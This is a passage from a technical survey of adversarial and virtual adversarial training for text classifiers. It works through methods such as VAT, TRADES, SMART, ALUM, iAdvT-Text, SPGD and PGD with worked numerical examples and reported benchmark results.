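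Miyato and colleagues found that the negative log-likelihood on IMDB test reviews stayed low throughout virtual adversarial training, but eventually began to rise under ordinary and adversarial training.

### A gradient that vanishes

The one-step formula for the adversarial loss follows the gradient at the unperturbed text. That doesn't work here, because the divergence has its minimum, zero, at $r = 0$, and the gradient of a smooth function is zero at a minimum. In the one-word example, the gradient of the divergence is

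$$\nabla_r \mathrm{KL} = \big(\sigma(w\cdot(s+r)) - \sigma(w\cdot s)\big)\,w,$$

and the bracket is zero at $r=0$. For the adversarial loss the corresponding factor is $0.731 - 1 = -0.269$, so there is a direction to follow from the start.

The second derivatives of the divergence are the first to give useful information. Near $r=0$ the divergence is approximately $\tfrac12 r^\top H r$, where $H$ is the matrix of its second derivatives with respect to $r$. The vector of length $\epsilon$ that maximises this approximation points along the eigenvector of $H$ with the largest eigenvalue. Computing $H$ directly is infeasible for text, because it would have about 3.7 billion entries for an average IMDB review.

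Power iteration finds the eigenvector without the matrix. It starts from a random unit vector $d$, multiplies it by $H$ and rescales the result to length 1. Each multiplication stretches the part of $d$ along the top eigenvector more than any other part, so repeating the step turns $d$ towards that eigenvector. The product $Hd$ is the rate at which the gradient changes along $d$. Since the gradient at zero is zero, one gradient a short distance $\xi$ away is enough to estimate it:

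$$Hd \approx \frac{1}{\xi}\,\nabla_r \mathrm{KL}\,\Big|_{r=\xi d}.$$

With a single iteration, the procedure for each text is as follows.

1. Compute the clean prediction and hold it constant.
2. Add a small random vector $\xi d$ to the embeddings, run the classifier again and compute the divergence from the clean prediction.
3. Backpropagate the divergence to the embeddings to get $g$, and set $r = \epsilon g/\|g\|$.

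Miyato, Maeda and colleagues used $\xi = 10^{-6}$ and were surprised to find that a single iteration was enough, and more brought no substantial improvement. An update with one iteration takes three backward passes, compared with two for one-step adversarial training.

The structure of $H$ partly explains this. At $r=0$, $H = J^\top(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top)J$, where $J$ contains the derivatives of the label scores with respect to the embeddings. With $m$ labels, $H$ has at most $m-1$ nonzero eigenvalues. With two labels there is only one, so $Hd$ points along the corresponding eigenvector for every $d$ that is not perpendicular to it. One iteration then finds this direction exactly, apart from the error due to a finite $\xi$, however deep the network is. For RCV1, a collection of Reuters news articles that Miyato and colleagues sorted into 55 topics, one iteration gives a mixture of directions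 weighted towards the most sensitive ones.

### The missing sign

In the one-word example, $H = p(1-p)\,ww^\top = 0.197\,ww^\top$. With $d = (1, 0)$ and $\xi = 0.1$, the score rises to 1.06 and the probability of label 1 rises from 0.731 to 0.743, so $g = 0.0116 \times (0.6, 0.8)$. Rescaling to $\epsilon = 0.5$ gives $r = (0.3, 0.4)$. This $r$ points along $w$, as it should, but raises the score to 1.5 and makes the classifier more confident. Starting from $d = (-1, 0)$ gives $r = (-0.3, -0.4)$, the perturbation that adversarial training would choose if the correct label is 1.

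| Perturbation | Score | Loss if label 1 is correct | Loss if label 0 is correct | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.3, −0.4) | 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.974 | 0.026 |
| none | 1.0 | 0.313 | 1.313 | 0 |
| (0.3, 0.4) | 1.5 | 0.201 | 1.701 | 0.023 |

The exact divergence is slightly larger on the side towards the decision boundary. The second-order approximation is 0.025 on both sides, because reversing the sign of $r$ leaves $r^\top H r$ unchanged. The random starting vector therefore determines which side the method perturbs, and each side comes up half the time. If label 1 is correct, half the perturbations make the text easier to classify. These still penalise sensitivity to changes along $w$, but they don't train the classifier on the change that makes the text harder to classify. An implementation could evaluate both $r$ and $-r$ and keep the one with the larger divergence, but this would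 require extra forward passes.

### What happens when the prediction is wrong

Suppose the correct label of the one-word text is 0. The classifier gives label 1 a probability of 0.731, so its prediction is wrong and the clean loss is 1.313. The worst perturbation for the adversarial loss is now $(0.3, 0.4)$, which raises the loss to 1.701. One gradient step of size 1 on the adversarial loss takes the clean score from 1.0 to −0.43, so the classifier then correctly predicts label 0.

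The KL term does not contain the label, so its value is the same as before and its target is the wrong prediction. At its worst perturbation, $(-0.3, -0.4)$, a step of size 1 on this term strengthens the error, raising the clean score to 1.08 and the loss on the correct label to 1.373. If the power iteration returns the opposite direction, the step lowers the score to 0.85. This weakens the wrong prediction only by shrinking the weights, which would weaken a correct prediction equally.

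For a labelled text, the ordinary loss outweighs this effect. It lowers the score by 0.91 on its own, and with the KL term added, the score still falls from 1.0 to 0.17. An unlabelled text has no ordinary loss to correct it, so if the classifier starts with many wrong predictions on unlabelled text, the KL term can entrench them.

The two penalties are also largest on different texts. In the linear case, the adversarial loss adds about $\epsilon(1-p_y)\|w\|$ to the clean loss, where $p_y$ is the probability of the correct label, so its penalty is largest when the classifier is confidently wrong. The KL term is about $\tfrac12\epsilon^2 p(1-p)\|w\|^2$, which is largest when the classifier is undecided. If the score is 5.0 and the correct label is 0, the factor $1-p_y$ is 0.993, close to its maximum of 1, but $p(1-p)$ is only 0.007, so the KL term is close to zero.

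The two penalties also respond differently to $\epsilon$. Cutting $\epsilon$ from 0.5 to 0.05 in the example reduces the rise in adversarial loss from 0.161 to 0.014, while the KL divergence falls from 0.026 to 0.00025. A weight that works for one penalty, or at one $\epsilon$, won't necessarily work for another. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues kept $\alpha = 1$ and tuned only $\epsilon$.

### TRADES: splitting the robust error

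Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, arrived at a similar penalty while working on the defence of image classifiers. They define the robust error as the share of inputs for which some perturbation within $\epsilon$ produces a wrong prediction. Each such input is either already misclassified or classified correctly but within $\epsilon$ of the decision boundary. The robust error is therefore the ordinary error plus a "boundary error", the share of inputs of the second kind.

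Both quantities count mistakes, so gradient methods can't minimise them directly. Zhang and colleagues replace them with smooth upper bounds and name the resulting method TRADES. In the KL form that *SORA* (2026) gives, the objective for one text is

$$-\log p(y\mid s;\theta) + \beta \max_{\|r\|\le\epsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big[p(\cdot\mid s;\theta)\,\big\|\,p(\cdot\mid s+r;\theta)\big].$$

The boundary error counts only inputs with correct predictions, but the bound drops this condition. Dropping it removes the label from the second term, which allows the use of unlabelled data. The penalty then also applies to inputs with wrong predictions, which don't count towards the boundary error.

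TRADES differs from virtual adversarial training in its inner search, which starts from a small random perturbation to avoid the zero gradient and then takes several steps of projected gradient descent instead of a power iteration. It also lets both predictions depend on the current $\theta$, so the clean prediction can move too. For the misclassified one-word text, a step of size 1 on this version of the KL term lowers the clean score from 1.0 to 0.96, whereas with a constant target the score rose to 1.08. This avoids strengthening the error in this case, although the KL term still contains no information about which label is right.

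The weight $\beta$ sets the trade-off between accuracy on clean inputs and accuracy under attack, which can conflict. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which inputs lie on a line and the correct label alternates every $\epsilon$. A classifier that labels every point correctly has 0% error on clean inputs and 100% under attack, while one that always answers "positive" has 50% on both. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 5 increased accuracy under attack from 26.5% to 50.6% and reduced clean accuracy from 91.3% to 81.7%.

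They also compared TRADES with a penalty on the difference between the perturbed prediction and the correct label. Under a 20-step attack on CIFAR-10, TRADES with $\beta = 6$ kept 56.6% accuracy and the label-based penalty kept 45.9%, with clean accuracies of 84.9% and 85.3%. This is strong evidence for the KL term on images. However, *THAT* (2021) argues that when there are many labels, those with very low probability dominate the sum in the KL divergence. *Robust Alignment* (2026), an image study, reviews penalties for inconsistent predictions and concludes that they mainly reduce overfitting late in training, reporting only slight gains when each model is evaluated at its best point in training.

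### SMART: limiting how far predictions move

Jiang, He and colleagues (2019), in *SMART*, brought the penalty to the fine-tuning of pretrained language models, where a very large network can easily overfit a small labelled set. They use the symmetric divergence

$$\ell_s(p,q) = \mathrm{KL}[p\,\|\,q] + \mathrm{KL}[q\,\|\,p],$$

which in the running example is 0.054 at a score of 0.5 and 0.043 at 1.5. They limit each coordinate of the perturbation separately, to $10^{-5}$, and weight the penalty by 1, 3 or 5.

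The method's second component restricts each update of the parameters. At update $t+1$ it solves

$$\theta_{t+1} = \underset{\theta}{\arg\min}\; F(\theta) + \frac{\mu}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \ell_s\big(p(\cdot\mid s_i;\theta),\,p(\cdot\mid s_i;\theta_t)\big),$$

where $F$ is the ordinary loss plus the smoothness penalty. Jiang and colleagues call this Bregman proximal point optimisation. It limits how far the predictions on the training texts move in one update, and limits the parameters only indirectly. A rescaling of embeddings and weights that leaves every prediction unchanged would cost nothing. In practice they replace $\theta_t$ with a running average of past parameters and take one optimiser step per update.

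Their ablation uses BERT on five tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. In MNLI and RTE, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another; in QNLI, whether a sentence answers a question; in SST, whether a film review is positive; and in MRPC, whether two sentences are paraphrases. The figures are development-set accuracies, except for MRPC, where they match the F1 scores (a combination of precision and recall) that the paper gives elsewhere.

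| Task | Ordinary fine-tuning | SMART without the smoothness penalty | SMART without the limit on updates | Full SMART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 84.5 | 84.8 | 85.4 | 85.6 |
| RTE | 63.5 | 70.8 | 71.2 | 71.2 |
| QNLI | 91.1 | 91.3 | 91.6 | 91.7 |
| SST | 92.9 | 92.8 | 92.9 | 93.0 |
| MRPC | 89.0 | 90.8 | 91.2 | 91.3 |

On MNLI, which has 393,000 training pairs, the adversarial penalty accounts for most of the gain. On RTE, which has about 2,500, either component alone gives nearly the whole 7.7-point gain, so most of it doesn't require adversarial perturbations. The RTE results suggest that the two components largely have the same effect, preventing overfitting, although Jiang and colleagues conclude that they complement each other.

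Results were less encouraging in a small independent trial, *BERTer* (2024), which applied the smoothness penalty to three tasks without the limit on updates. Accuracy improved only on paraphrase detection.

### ALUM: the same penalty during pretraining

*Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) extended the penalty to pretraining, in which BERT learns to fill in masked words. Its method, ALUM, adds $\alpha$ times the worst-case divergence to the ordinary loss, with $\alpha = 10$ for pretraining and $\alpha = 1$ for fine-tuning. ALUM leaves out SMART's limit on updates. Training starts with the ordinary loss and adds the penalty later, which Liu, Cheng and colleagues found made the limit largely unnecessary.

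A penalty without labels suits masked-word prediction, where the label is the word the writer used but several others would often fit just as well. A label-based adversarial loss trains the model to predict the writer's word even under perturbation, whereas the KL term trains it to keep the probabilities it gave without the perturbation. Liu and colleagues say that virtual adversarial training was better than the label-based kind, especially with noisy labels. Their evidence is that pretraining benefited from a larger $\alpha$, which shows that the penalty helped but doesn't compare it with a label-based one.

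The ALUM experiments do test carefully whether the gain comes from extra computation. ALUM used the penalty for the last 500,000 of one million pretraining steps, and each of those steps took about 1.5 times as long as an ordinary one. The control was ordinary BERT trained for 1.6 million steps, which more than made up for the difference in computation.

| Pretraining | MNLI accuracy | SQuAD 1.1 F1 | ANLI test accuracy |
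|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 1.0 million steps | 84.5 | 88.5 | 47.4 |
| Ordinary, 1.6 million steps | 85.0 | 89.6 | 47.8 |
| ALUM, 1.0 million steps | 85.8 | 90.8 | 50.1 |

SQuAD tests question answering, and ANLI consists of sentence pairs that people wrote to fool language models. Longer training explains about half of the gain on SQuAD and less than a fifth of the gain on ANLI. For the larger model RoBERTa, another 100,000 steps of ordinary pretraining raised MNLI accuracy only from 90.2% to 90.3%, while ALUM raised it to 90.9%.

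SMART's inner search rescales the gradient so that its largest entry is 1, then takes one step of size $10^{-3}$ inside a limit of $10^{-5}$. Most coordinates with a noticeable gradient therefore end up at the limit, much as in the fast gradient sign method. ALUM's pseudocode has the same constants but omits the rescaling. Since the gradient is almost zero near the clean text, the perturbation in a literal implementation might hardly move from its random start.

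### Labels or predictions?

Miyato, Maeda and colleagues compared these objectives on handwritten digits, training the same network with all 60,000 labels. The test error was 1.11% for ordinary training, 0.84% for random perturbations with a KL penalty, 0.71% for the label-based adversarial loss with a Euclidean limit, and 0.64% for virtual adversarial training. The standard deviations of the last two were 0.03 and 0.05 points, so virtual adversarial training had a small advantage over the label-based loss even without unlabelled data.

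For text, the nearest equivalent is Jiang and colleagues' comparison of SMART on RoBERTa with three label-based methods that search for the perturbation in several steps. SMART scored 91.1% on MNLI and 92.0% on RTE, while FreeLB, the best of the three, scored 90.6% and 88.1%. FreeLB was ahead on two of the eight tasks. Jiang and colleagues also write that SMART beat the other two methods on all eight, but in their table both scored slightly higher than SMART on QQP, a set of question pairs (92.5% against 92.4%). More importantly, SMART includes the limit on updates, which had a large effect on RTE by itself, so the comparison can't show how much the KL term contributed.

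Jiang and colleagues also report evidence that fits the argument about noisy labels. Five people had labelled each pair in part of MNLI, and SMART's advantage over ordinary fine-tuning was greatest on the pairs where the labellers disagreed most.

Recent work on text has not settled the question. Wang and Lin (2025), in *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, compared seven defences on six datasets. The defences included three label-based embedding methods but not TRADES, SMART or ALUM. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025) objects that penalties on changed predictions depend on the particular adversarial examples used in training and may not help against new attacks. It adds that their strength is hard to set, since a strong penalty may reduce clean accuracy and a weak one helps only a little. Both objections also apply to label-based terms.

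*Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR* (2026) applies the penalty outside classification, to reinforcement learning for models that handle both images and text. It perturbs the prompt's embeddings and averages the KL divergence over the tokens of the answer. The clean prediction is again a constant target, but the arguments of the divergence are reversed, to $\mathrm{KL}[p_{\text{perturbed}}\,\|\,p_{\text{clean}}]$. In the one-word example, the reversed form gives 0.028 at a score of 0.5 and 0.021 at 1.5, so it distinguishes the two sides a little more clearly.

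## Restricting perturbations to directions between words

The perturbations defined so far move the embedding of every word in a text a little, in whatever direction changes the loss or the prediction most, and the result corresponds to no readable text. One can look up which word each embedding is moving towards, but that word is rarely informative. In two examples from Sato and colleagues, the unrestricted perturbation moved the misused word "practise" towards "UNFORTUNETELY" and the end-of-text marker towards "Analyze". A developer can't tell from this what confused the classifier or whether the correct label still applies. Sato and colleagues, and later Barham and Feizi, therefore allowed only directions that lead from one word to another.

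### iAdvT-Text: a weight for each direction

Sato and colleagues' method, iAdvT-Text (the "i" stands for "interpretable"), starts from unit vectors between words. If $s^{(t)}$ is the embedding at position $t$ and $v_k$ is the embedding of word $k$ in the vocabulary, the direction to word $k$ and the perturbation at position $t$ are

$$d_k^{(t)} = \frac{v_k - s^{(t)}}{\|v_k - s^{(t)}\|}, \qquad r^{(t)} = \sum_k \alpha_k^{(t)} d_k^{(t)}.$$

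The inner maximisation now searches over the weights $\alpha$, subject to $\|\alpha\|\le\epsilon$ for the whole text. A single gradient step gives

$$\alpha^{(t)} = \epsilon\,\frac{h^{(t)}}{\|h\|}, \qquad h^{(t)} = \nabla_{\alpha^{(t)}}\,\ell,$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on the text and $h$ collects the gradients for all positions. By the chain rule, with the weights starting at zero, $h_k^{(t)} = d_k^{(t)}\cdot\nabla_{s^{(t)}}\ell$. This is the rate at which the loss rises as the word moves towards word $k$, so each direction gets a weight proportional to that rate.

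A vocabulary of 87,008 words has about 7.6 billion directions from one word to another. Sato and colleagues therefore used only the ten nearest neighbours of each word and treated all other weights as zero.

In the one-word example, suppose the word has two neighbours, in the directions $(-1, 0)$ and $(0, -1)$. The gradient of the loss is $(-0.161, -0.215)$, so the loss rises at rates of 0.161 and 0.215 along these directions. Rescaling the rates to $\epsilon = 0.5$ gives weights of 0.3 and 0.4, so the perturbation is $(-0.3, -0.4)$. This is the same as without the restriction, because the two directions are perpendicular and span the whole plane.

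If the ten neighbours lay in random directions in 256 dimensions, they would capture only about 20% of the gradient's length, and the method would need roughly five times the $\epsilon$ to raise the loss as much, to first order. Real neighbours don't lie in random directions, but Sato and colleagues did use a larger $\epsilon$ for iAdvT-Text (15) than for the unrestricted method (5).

The weights can also be negative. If the first neighbour lay in the direction $(1, 0)$ instead, its weight would be −0.3, and the same perturbation would move the word away from that neighbour. Barham and Feizi object to allowing negative weights because moving away from one word doesn't identify a replacement.

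To turn perturbations into text, Sato and colleagues find the word with the largest perturbation and replace it with the word that perturbation points to. In one negative review, changing "this sorry movie" to "that sorry movie" made the classifier predict positive. In a task where a model marks ungrammatical words, changing "thank you for having choose" to "thank you for having choosing" made the model miss the error. Both are adversarial examples because the correct answer stays the same. However, the classifier trains on vectors that lie part of the way towards several neighbouring words at once, never on the replaced words themselves.

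### SPGD: one neighbour, and only some of the words

Barham and Feizi's sparse projected gradient descent (SPGD) moves each word it perturbs in only one direction and leaves most words unchanged.

1. Compute the unrestricted perturbation $r_i$ of each word $i$. The method allows several gradient steps here, but the reported experiment used one.
2. Among the unit directions to the word's $K$ nearest neighbours, find the direction $u_i$ with the largest dot product $r_i\cdot u_i$, and replace $r_i$ with its projection $(r_i\cdot u_i)\,u_i$.
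3. Rank the words by the length of their original $r_i$, and set the perturbations of the lowest-ranked words to zero. A sparsity factor $\sigma$ determines how many.

In the running example, $r = (-0.3, -0.4)$ has a dot product of 0.3 with $(-1, 0)$ and 0.4 with $(0, -1)$. The second is larger, so SPGD projects $r$ onto $(0, -1)$ and returns $(0, -0.4)$. The perturbed embedding is $(1.0, 0.1)$, its score is 0.68, and the loss is 0.410, compared with 0.474 for the unrestricted $r$. Part of the difference comes from the projection shortening the step from 0.5 to 0.4. A step of length 0.5 in the same direction would give a loss of 0.437.

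Projection shortens real embedding perturbations much more. If a word's 15 neighbours lay in random directions in 256 dimensions, the one best aligned with $r_i$ would typically have a cosine of only 0.11 with it, so about a ninth of the length would remain. This probably explains why Barham and Feizi needed $\epsilon = 25$.

Their description of the third step contradicts itself. For a text of $N$ words, they set the $\lfloor(1-\sigma)N\rfloor$ smallest perturbations to zero in the prose, but keep only the $\lfloor(1-\sigma)N\rfloor$ largest in the algorithm. With $\sigma = 0.75$ and a review of 240 words, the prose version perturbs 180 words and the algorithm perturbs 60. The two agree at $\sigma = 0.5$, the value in the paper's illustration. The researchers almost certainly ran the algorithm's version, since they label the result "75% sparsity" and say the method changes only a few words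 per text.

As noted earlier, the algorithm's pseudocode rescales each word's gradient separately, so after one step every $r_i$ has length $\epsilon$ and the words cannot be ranked by length. The ranking works only if the implementation divides by the length of the whole text's gradient instead.

*TAVAT* (2020) applies a milder form of the same idea. It keeps all the perturbations but allows larger ones for words with larger gradients.

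### Perplexity and accuracy on IMDB

Barham and Feizi wanted perturbed reviews to remain plausible as text, which they measured by perplexity under an LSTM language model trained on IMDB reviews. The model gives each word a probability based on the words before it. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood per word, so lower values indicate more probable text. A perplexity of 118 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 118 equally likely words.

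Of the five LSTM classifiers trained, one started from random weights and four from the language model's weights. Three of those four also used adversarial training.

| Training | $\epsilon$ | Perplexity of the perturbed text | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random start, no perturbation | | | 89.83% |
| Pretrained, no perturbation | | 117.93 (original text) | 92.69% |
| Pretrained, unrestricted perturbation | 5 | 122.53 | 93.58% |
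| Pretrained, iAdvT-Text | 15 | 123.86 | 93.58% |
| Pretrained, SPGD | 25 | 119.02 | 93.54% |

SPGD raised perplexity by 1.09, compared with 4.60 for the unrestricted perturbation. Its increase was 24% as large, close to the 25% of words that SPGD moves at 75% sparsity. Sparsity alone could therefore account for almost the whole improvement. Barham and Feizi don't report a run with only sparsity or only projection. They also don't report the lengths of the final perturbations, so SPGD's text may also be more probable simply because its words moved a shorter distance.

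iAdvT-Text produced less probable text than the unrestricted method, even though it restricts the directions to real words. Barham and Feizi suspect the larger $\epsilon$ and the lack of any limit on how many neighbours contribute.

It is also unclear what these perplexities measure. A language model scores words, but most perturbed vectors lie between words, and Barham and Feizi don't explain how they scored them. Replacing every word of a review with a neighbour should raise perplexity by far more than 5%, so they probably fed the perturbed vectors to the model and had it predict the original words. If so, the figures show how much a perturbation worsens a language model's predictions, which is only loosely related to how well a person could read the result.

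### Do realistic perturbations regularise better?

Barham and Feizi conclude that their results strongly suggest that "more realistic adversarial examples regularize better", but their accuracies don't support this. Of the three adversarial methods, SPGD had the most probable text but the lowest accuracy, while iAdvT-Text had the least probable text and tied for the highest accuracy. The differences are also tiny. A gap of 0.04 points is 10 reviews out of 25,000, and each accuracy has a sampling error of about 0.16 points.

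The design of the experiment doesn't strengthen the claim either. Barham and Feizi used one dataset, ran every evaluation at least five times and kept the best result, which hides the variation between runs. They also tuned $K$, $\epsilon$ and $\sigma$ for SPGD but took the settings for the other two methods from Sato and colleagues. This gave SPGD an advantage, but it still didn't outperform them. Their only direct evidence is a remark, without figures, that higher sparsity gave better test accuracy.

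The results do support a weaker conclusion, that moving about 60 words of a review, each along a single line, improved accuracy nearly as much as moving all the words in any direction.

Sato and colleagues had expected their restriction to reduce accuracy and were surprised when iAdvT-Text did better than the unrestricted method on four of five classification datasets. Elec contains product reviews, and DBpedia contains encyclopaedia entries sorted by topic. The virtual columns use the KL penalty instead of the label-based loss. All figures are test error rates.

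| Dataset | No perturbation | Unrestricted | iAdvT-Text | Virtual, unrestricted | Virtual, word directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 7.05% | 6.12% | 6.08% | 5.69% | 5.66% |
| Elec | 6.24% | 5.94% | 5.58% | 5.66% | 5.18% |
| RCV1 | 12.01% | 10.93% | 10.07% | 11.80% | 11.68% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 17.36% | 15.84% | 14.24% | 14.26% | 14.12% |
| DBpedia | 0.94% | 0.92% | 0.99% | 0.91% | 0.93% |

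These results suggest that the directions to real words carry useful information for generalisation. The gain on Rotten Tomatoes looks large but amounts to 17 of the 1,066 test snippets. The gains on Elec and RCV1 are stronger evidence because those test sets are much larger, although Sato and colleagues say that their baseline for RCV1 was somewhat weak.

Two of their controls on IMDB count against the suggestion. Moving words towards randomly chosen near neighbours gave an error of 6.69%, hardly better than the 6.74% from random noise, so moving towards real words barely reduces error unless the gradient selects the directions. Moving each word only in its single best direction gave an error of 6.64%, and less than half the improvement from the unrestricted method. That variant resembles SPGD, which kept nearly all the improvement. SPGD's larger $\epsilon$ may explain the difference, but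 neither team tested this.

Later comparisons found almost no difference. Kitada and Iyatomi (2020), in *Attention Meets Perturbations*, trained the same LSTM with unrestricted perturbations and with iAdvT-Text on ten tasks, including sentiment, news topics and question answering, and tuned $\epsilon$ on validation data. Each method was ahead on five tasks. On the four text classification tasks the scores differed by at most 0.04 points, and the largest difference on any task was 0.3 points, or 3 questions out of 1,000. *Making Attention Mechanisms More Robust and Interpretable with Virtual Adversarial Training* (2021) repeats the comparison for the virtual versions on six datasets, where the largest difference was 0.09 points. These experiments make it unlikely that word directions help accuracy in general. They are weaker evidence about whether realism helps, because iAdvT-Text's perturbed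 text was the least probable in Barham and Feizi's measurements, and neither study included SPGD.

Editing the text itself allows a cleaner test of realism. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on misspelt words from DeepWordBug or on supposed synonyms from TextFooler. To check which were more realistic, they ran a spelling corrector, which filtered out 87.4% of the successful DeepWordBug examples but only 7.3% of the successful TextFooler examples. The table gives clean accuracy after each kind of training.

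| Dataset | Original text only | Misspelt words | Supposed synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes | 83.7% | 83.4% | 80.5% |
| Offensive tweets | 81.0% | 77.1% | 78.5% |
| AG News | 89.6% | 89.8% | 89.9% |

Training on the more realistic examples gave lower clean accuracy on one dataset, higher on another and about the same on the third. However, after the first pass through the data, the classifiers were trained only on altered text, whereas a regulariser normally keeps the original text in the loss. The more realistic examples did help with defence. Against PWWS, another synonym-substitution attack, accuracy on Rotten Tomatoes was 19.6% after training on misspellings and 27.5% after training on TextFooler's examples.

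*Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models* (Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues, 2022) found a similar division when comparing altered text with embedding perturbations on transformers. Training on altered text made the models more robust, but embedding perturbations, which can't be read as text, improved generalisation more. This is nearly the opposite of what Barham and Feizi proposed.

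The idea has better support for images. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, trained a separate image generator for each class and perturbed the generator's internal code instead of the pixels. The altered images were still plausible members of their class, for example a handwritten 8 without its tail. Training on them improved accuracy on new images. Their explanation is that the classifier could receive a realistic input with an unchanged label in ordinary use, so an error on it is an ordinary generalisation error. This argument depends on the label staying the same, which they tried to ensure by using one generator per class. Neither iAdvT-Text nor SPGD has a comparable safeguard.

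### When the neighbour is an antonym

The 10 or 15 neighbours that these methods search can include a word's antonym, as with "good" and "bad" in Miyato and colleagues' baseline model. The search also favours antonyms, because it looks for the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and replacing "good" with "bad" greatly raises the loss of a classifier that has learned about sentiment.

In Sato and colleagues' main illustration, iAdvT-Text moved "better" towards "worse" in a positive text, and they acknowledge that this might change the correct label to negative. Perplexity can't detect the problem because "worse" is about as probable as "better" in most sentences.

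Two things limit the damage from having antonyms among a word's neighbours. Adversarial training pushes antonyms apart, and SPGD recomputes the neighbours every 50 batches, so an antonym can drop out of the set during training. The perturbed vector also usually stays closer to the original word than to any other, so after a small step from "better" towards "worse", the classifier may still treat the vector as "better".

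But this second defence undermines the case for interpretability. If the perturbed vector still means "better", the label is still correct, but the text hasn't really changed. If it means "worse", a person can read the change, but the classifier is being trained to label a negative statement as positive.

Barham and Feizi write that clear label inversions are rare in SPGD's examples, but they give no count. They also concede that moving fewer words protects the label only indirectly. *FreeLB* (2019) argues that a word's meaning depends on its context, so it is unclear how to build label-preserving word replacements without human evaluation. It therefore uses unrestricted embedding perturbations. Other defences use lists of approved synonyms, which at least exclude the obvious antonyms.

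Barham and Feizi propose a more direct remedy, which they leave to future work. It adds a language model $p_l(x \mid y)$ that gives the probability of a text $x$ among texts with label $y$, and sets

$$r = -\epsilon\,\frac{g}{\|g\|}, \qquad g = \nabla_x\big[\log p(y\mid x) - \log p_l(x\mid y)\big].$$

This perturbation lowers the classifier's confidence in the correct label while keeping the text typical of that label. In a positive review, a step from "better" towards "worse" would score well on the term for lowering confidence. It would score badly on the term for typicality if the language model has learned that positive reviews seldom use "worse" in that position.

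## Searching for the worst perturbation in several steps

Most of the methods described so far compute their perturbation from the gradient at a single point. That finds the exact worst case for the one-word text but can miss it in a network with an encoder, where the gradient's direction changes from point to point.

### When one step misses

Take a text of two words, each with a one-number embedding, and a network whose score depends partly on their product. Moving the first word by $a$ and the second by $b$ gives the correct label the score

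$$z = 1 - 0.4a - 4ab.$$

At $a = b = 0$ the loss is 0.313, as in the running example. The gradient there points only along $a$, because moving the second word alone doesn't change the loss. With $\epsilon = 0.5$, the one-step perturbation is therefore $(0.5, 0)$, which raises the loss only to 0.371. But moving the second word has more effect as the first one moves, and the worst perturbation, about $(0.376, 0.329)$, raises the loss to 0.532.

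Shorter steps, with a new gradient after each, come much closer. The table uses steps of 0.25.

| Step | Perturbation | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0) | 0.313 |
| 1 | (0.250, 0) | 0.341 |
| 2 | (0.343, 0.232) | 0.457 |
| 3 | (0.391, 0.312) | 0.531 |

The third step would have ended at a length of 0.661, outside the ball, so the search shortened the perturbation to 0.5.

This loss also has a lower peak of 0.425 near $(-0.326, -0.379)$, and a search that starts close to it gets stuck there. Mądry and colleagues tested how serious this problem is for image classifiers by restarting the search from 100,000 random points around each of five images. They found many separate peaks, but the losses at those peaks were very similar. *FreeLB* reports a similar check on RoBERTa, where searches from 100 random starts reached almost the same loss. Neither experiment can rule out a rare, much higher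 peak, but both suggest that one start is usually enough.

### The min-max objective and its algorithm

For embeddings, the pure min-max objective of Mądry and colleagues is

$$\min_\theta\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\; \max_{\|r_n\|\le\epsilon}\; -\log p(y_n\mid s_n+r_n;\theta).$$

Projected gradient descent (PGD) approximates the inner maximum by repeating the step

$$r_{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\!\left(r_t + \eta\,\frac{g_t}{\|g_t\|}\right), \qquad g_t = \nabla_r\,\ell(s+r_t),$$

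where $\ell$ is the loss on the text and $\eta$ is the step size. The projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ leaves a perturbation alone if its length is at most $\epsilon$, and otherwise multiplies it by $\epsilon/\|r\|$. After $K$ steps, the algorithm holds $r_K$ constant and updates the parameters on the loss at $s + r_K$.

For the one-word text, PGD starts from a zero perturbation and takes two steps of 0.25, first to $(-0.15, -0.2)$ and then to $(-0.3, -0.4)$. The losses at the three points are 0.313, 0.387 and 0.474, and PGD trains on the last loss. A single step of 0.5 would have reached the same final point.

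Each ascent step needs a forward and a backward pass through the whole network, as does the parameter update. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, therefore estimate that $K$-step PGD takes roughly $K+1$ times as much computation as ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, they report 5,418 minutes for seven-step training and 780 for ordinary training, a ratio of 6.9 rather than the expected 8.

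### Reusing gradients: FreeAT and YOPO

As in one-step training, the backward pass of an ascent step can also produce the parameter gradient with almost no extra computation. PGD uses only the parameter gradient from its final pass, while Shafahi and colleagues' "free" adversarial training (FreeAT) uses the gradient from every pass. FreeAT trains on each batch $m$ times in a row, each time using one backward pass to update both the parameters and the perturbation. It also divides the number of epochs by $m$, so the total computation is about the same as in ordinary training.

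With $m = 8$ on CIFAR-10, FreeAT took 785 minutes and reached 86.0% clean accuracy and 46.8% accuracy under a 20-step attack. Mądry and colleagues' network scored similarly, at 87.3% and 45.8%. *Fast is better than free* (2020) criticizes FreeAT for still taking over 10 hours on a task where ordinary training can take minutes. The two accounts are compatible because Shafahi and colleagues compared FreeAT with an ordinary training run that itself took 13 hours. Image researchers still use the method. For example, *Defense That Attacks* (2025) trains its robust models with it.

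FreeAT starts each batch from the perturbation left over from the previous batch, which *SORA* connects to the existence of universal perturbations, single changes that fool a network on many images. This reuse transfers badly to text because the same position in two reviews usually holds unrelated words.

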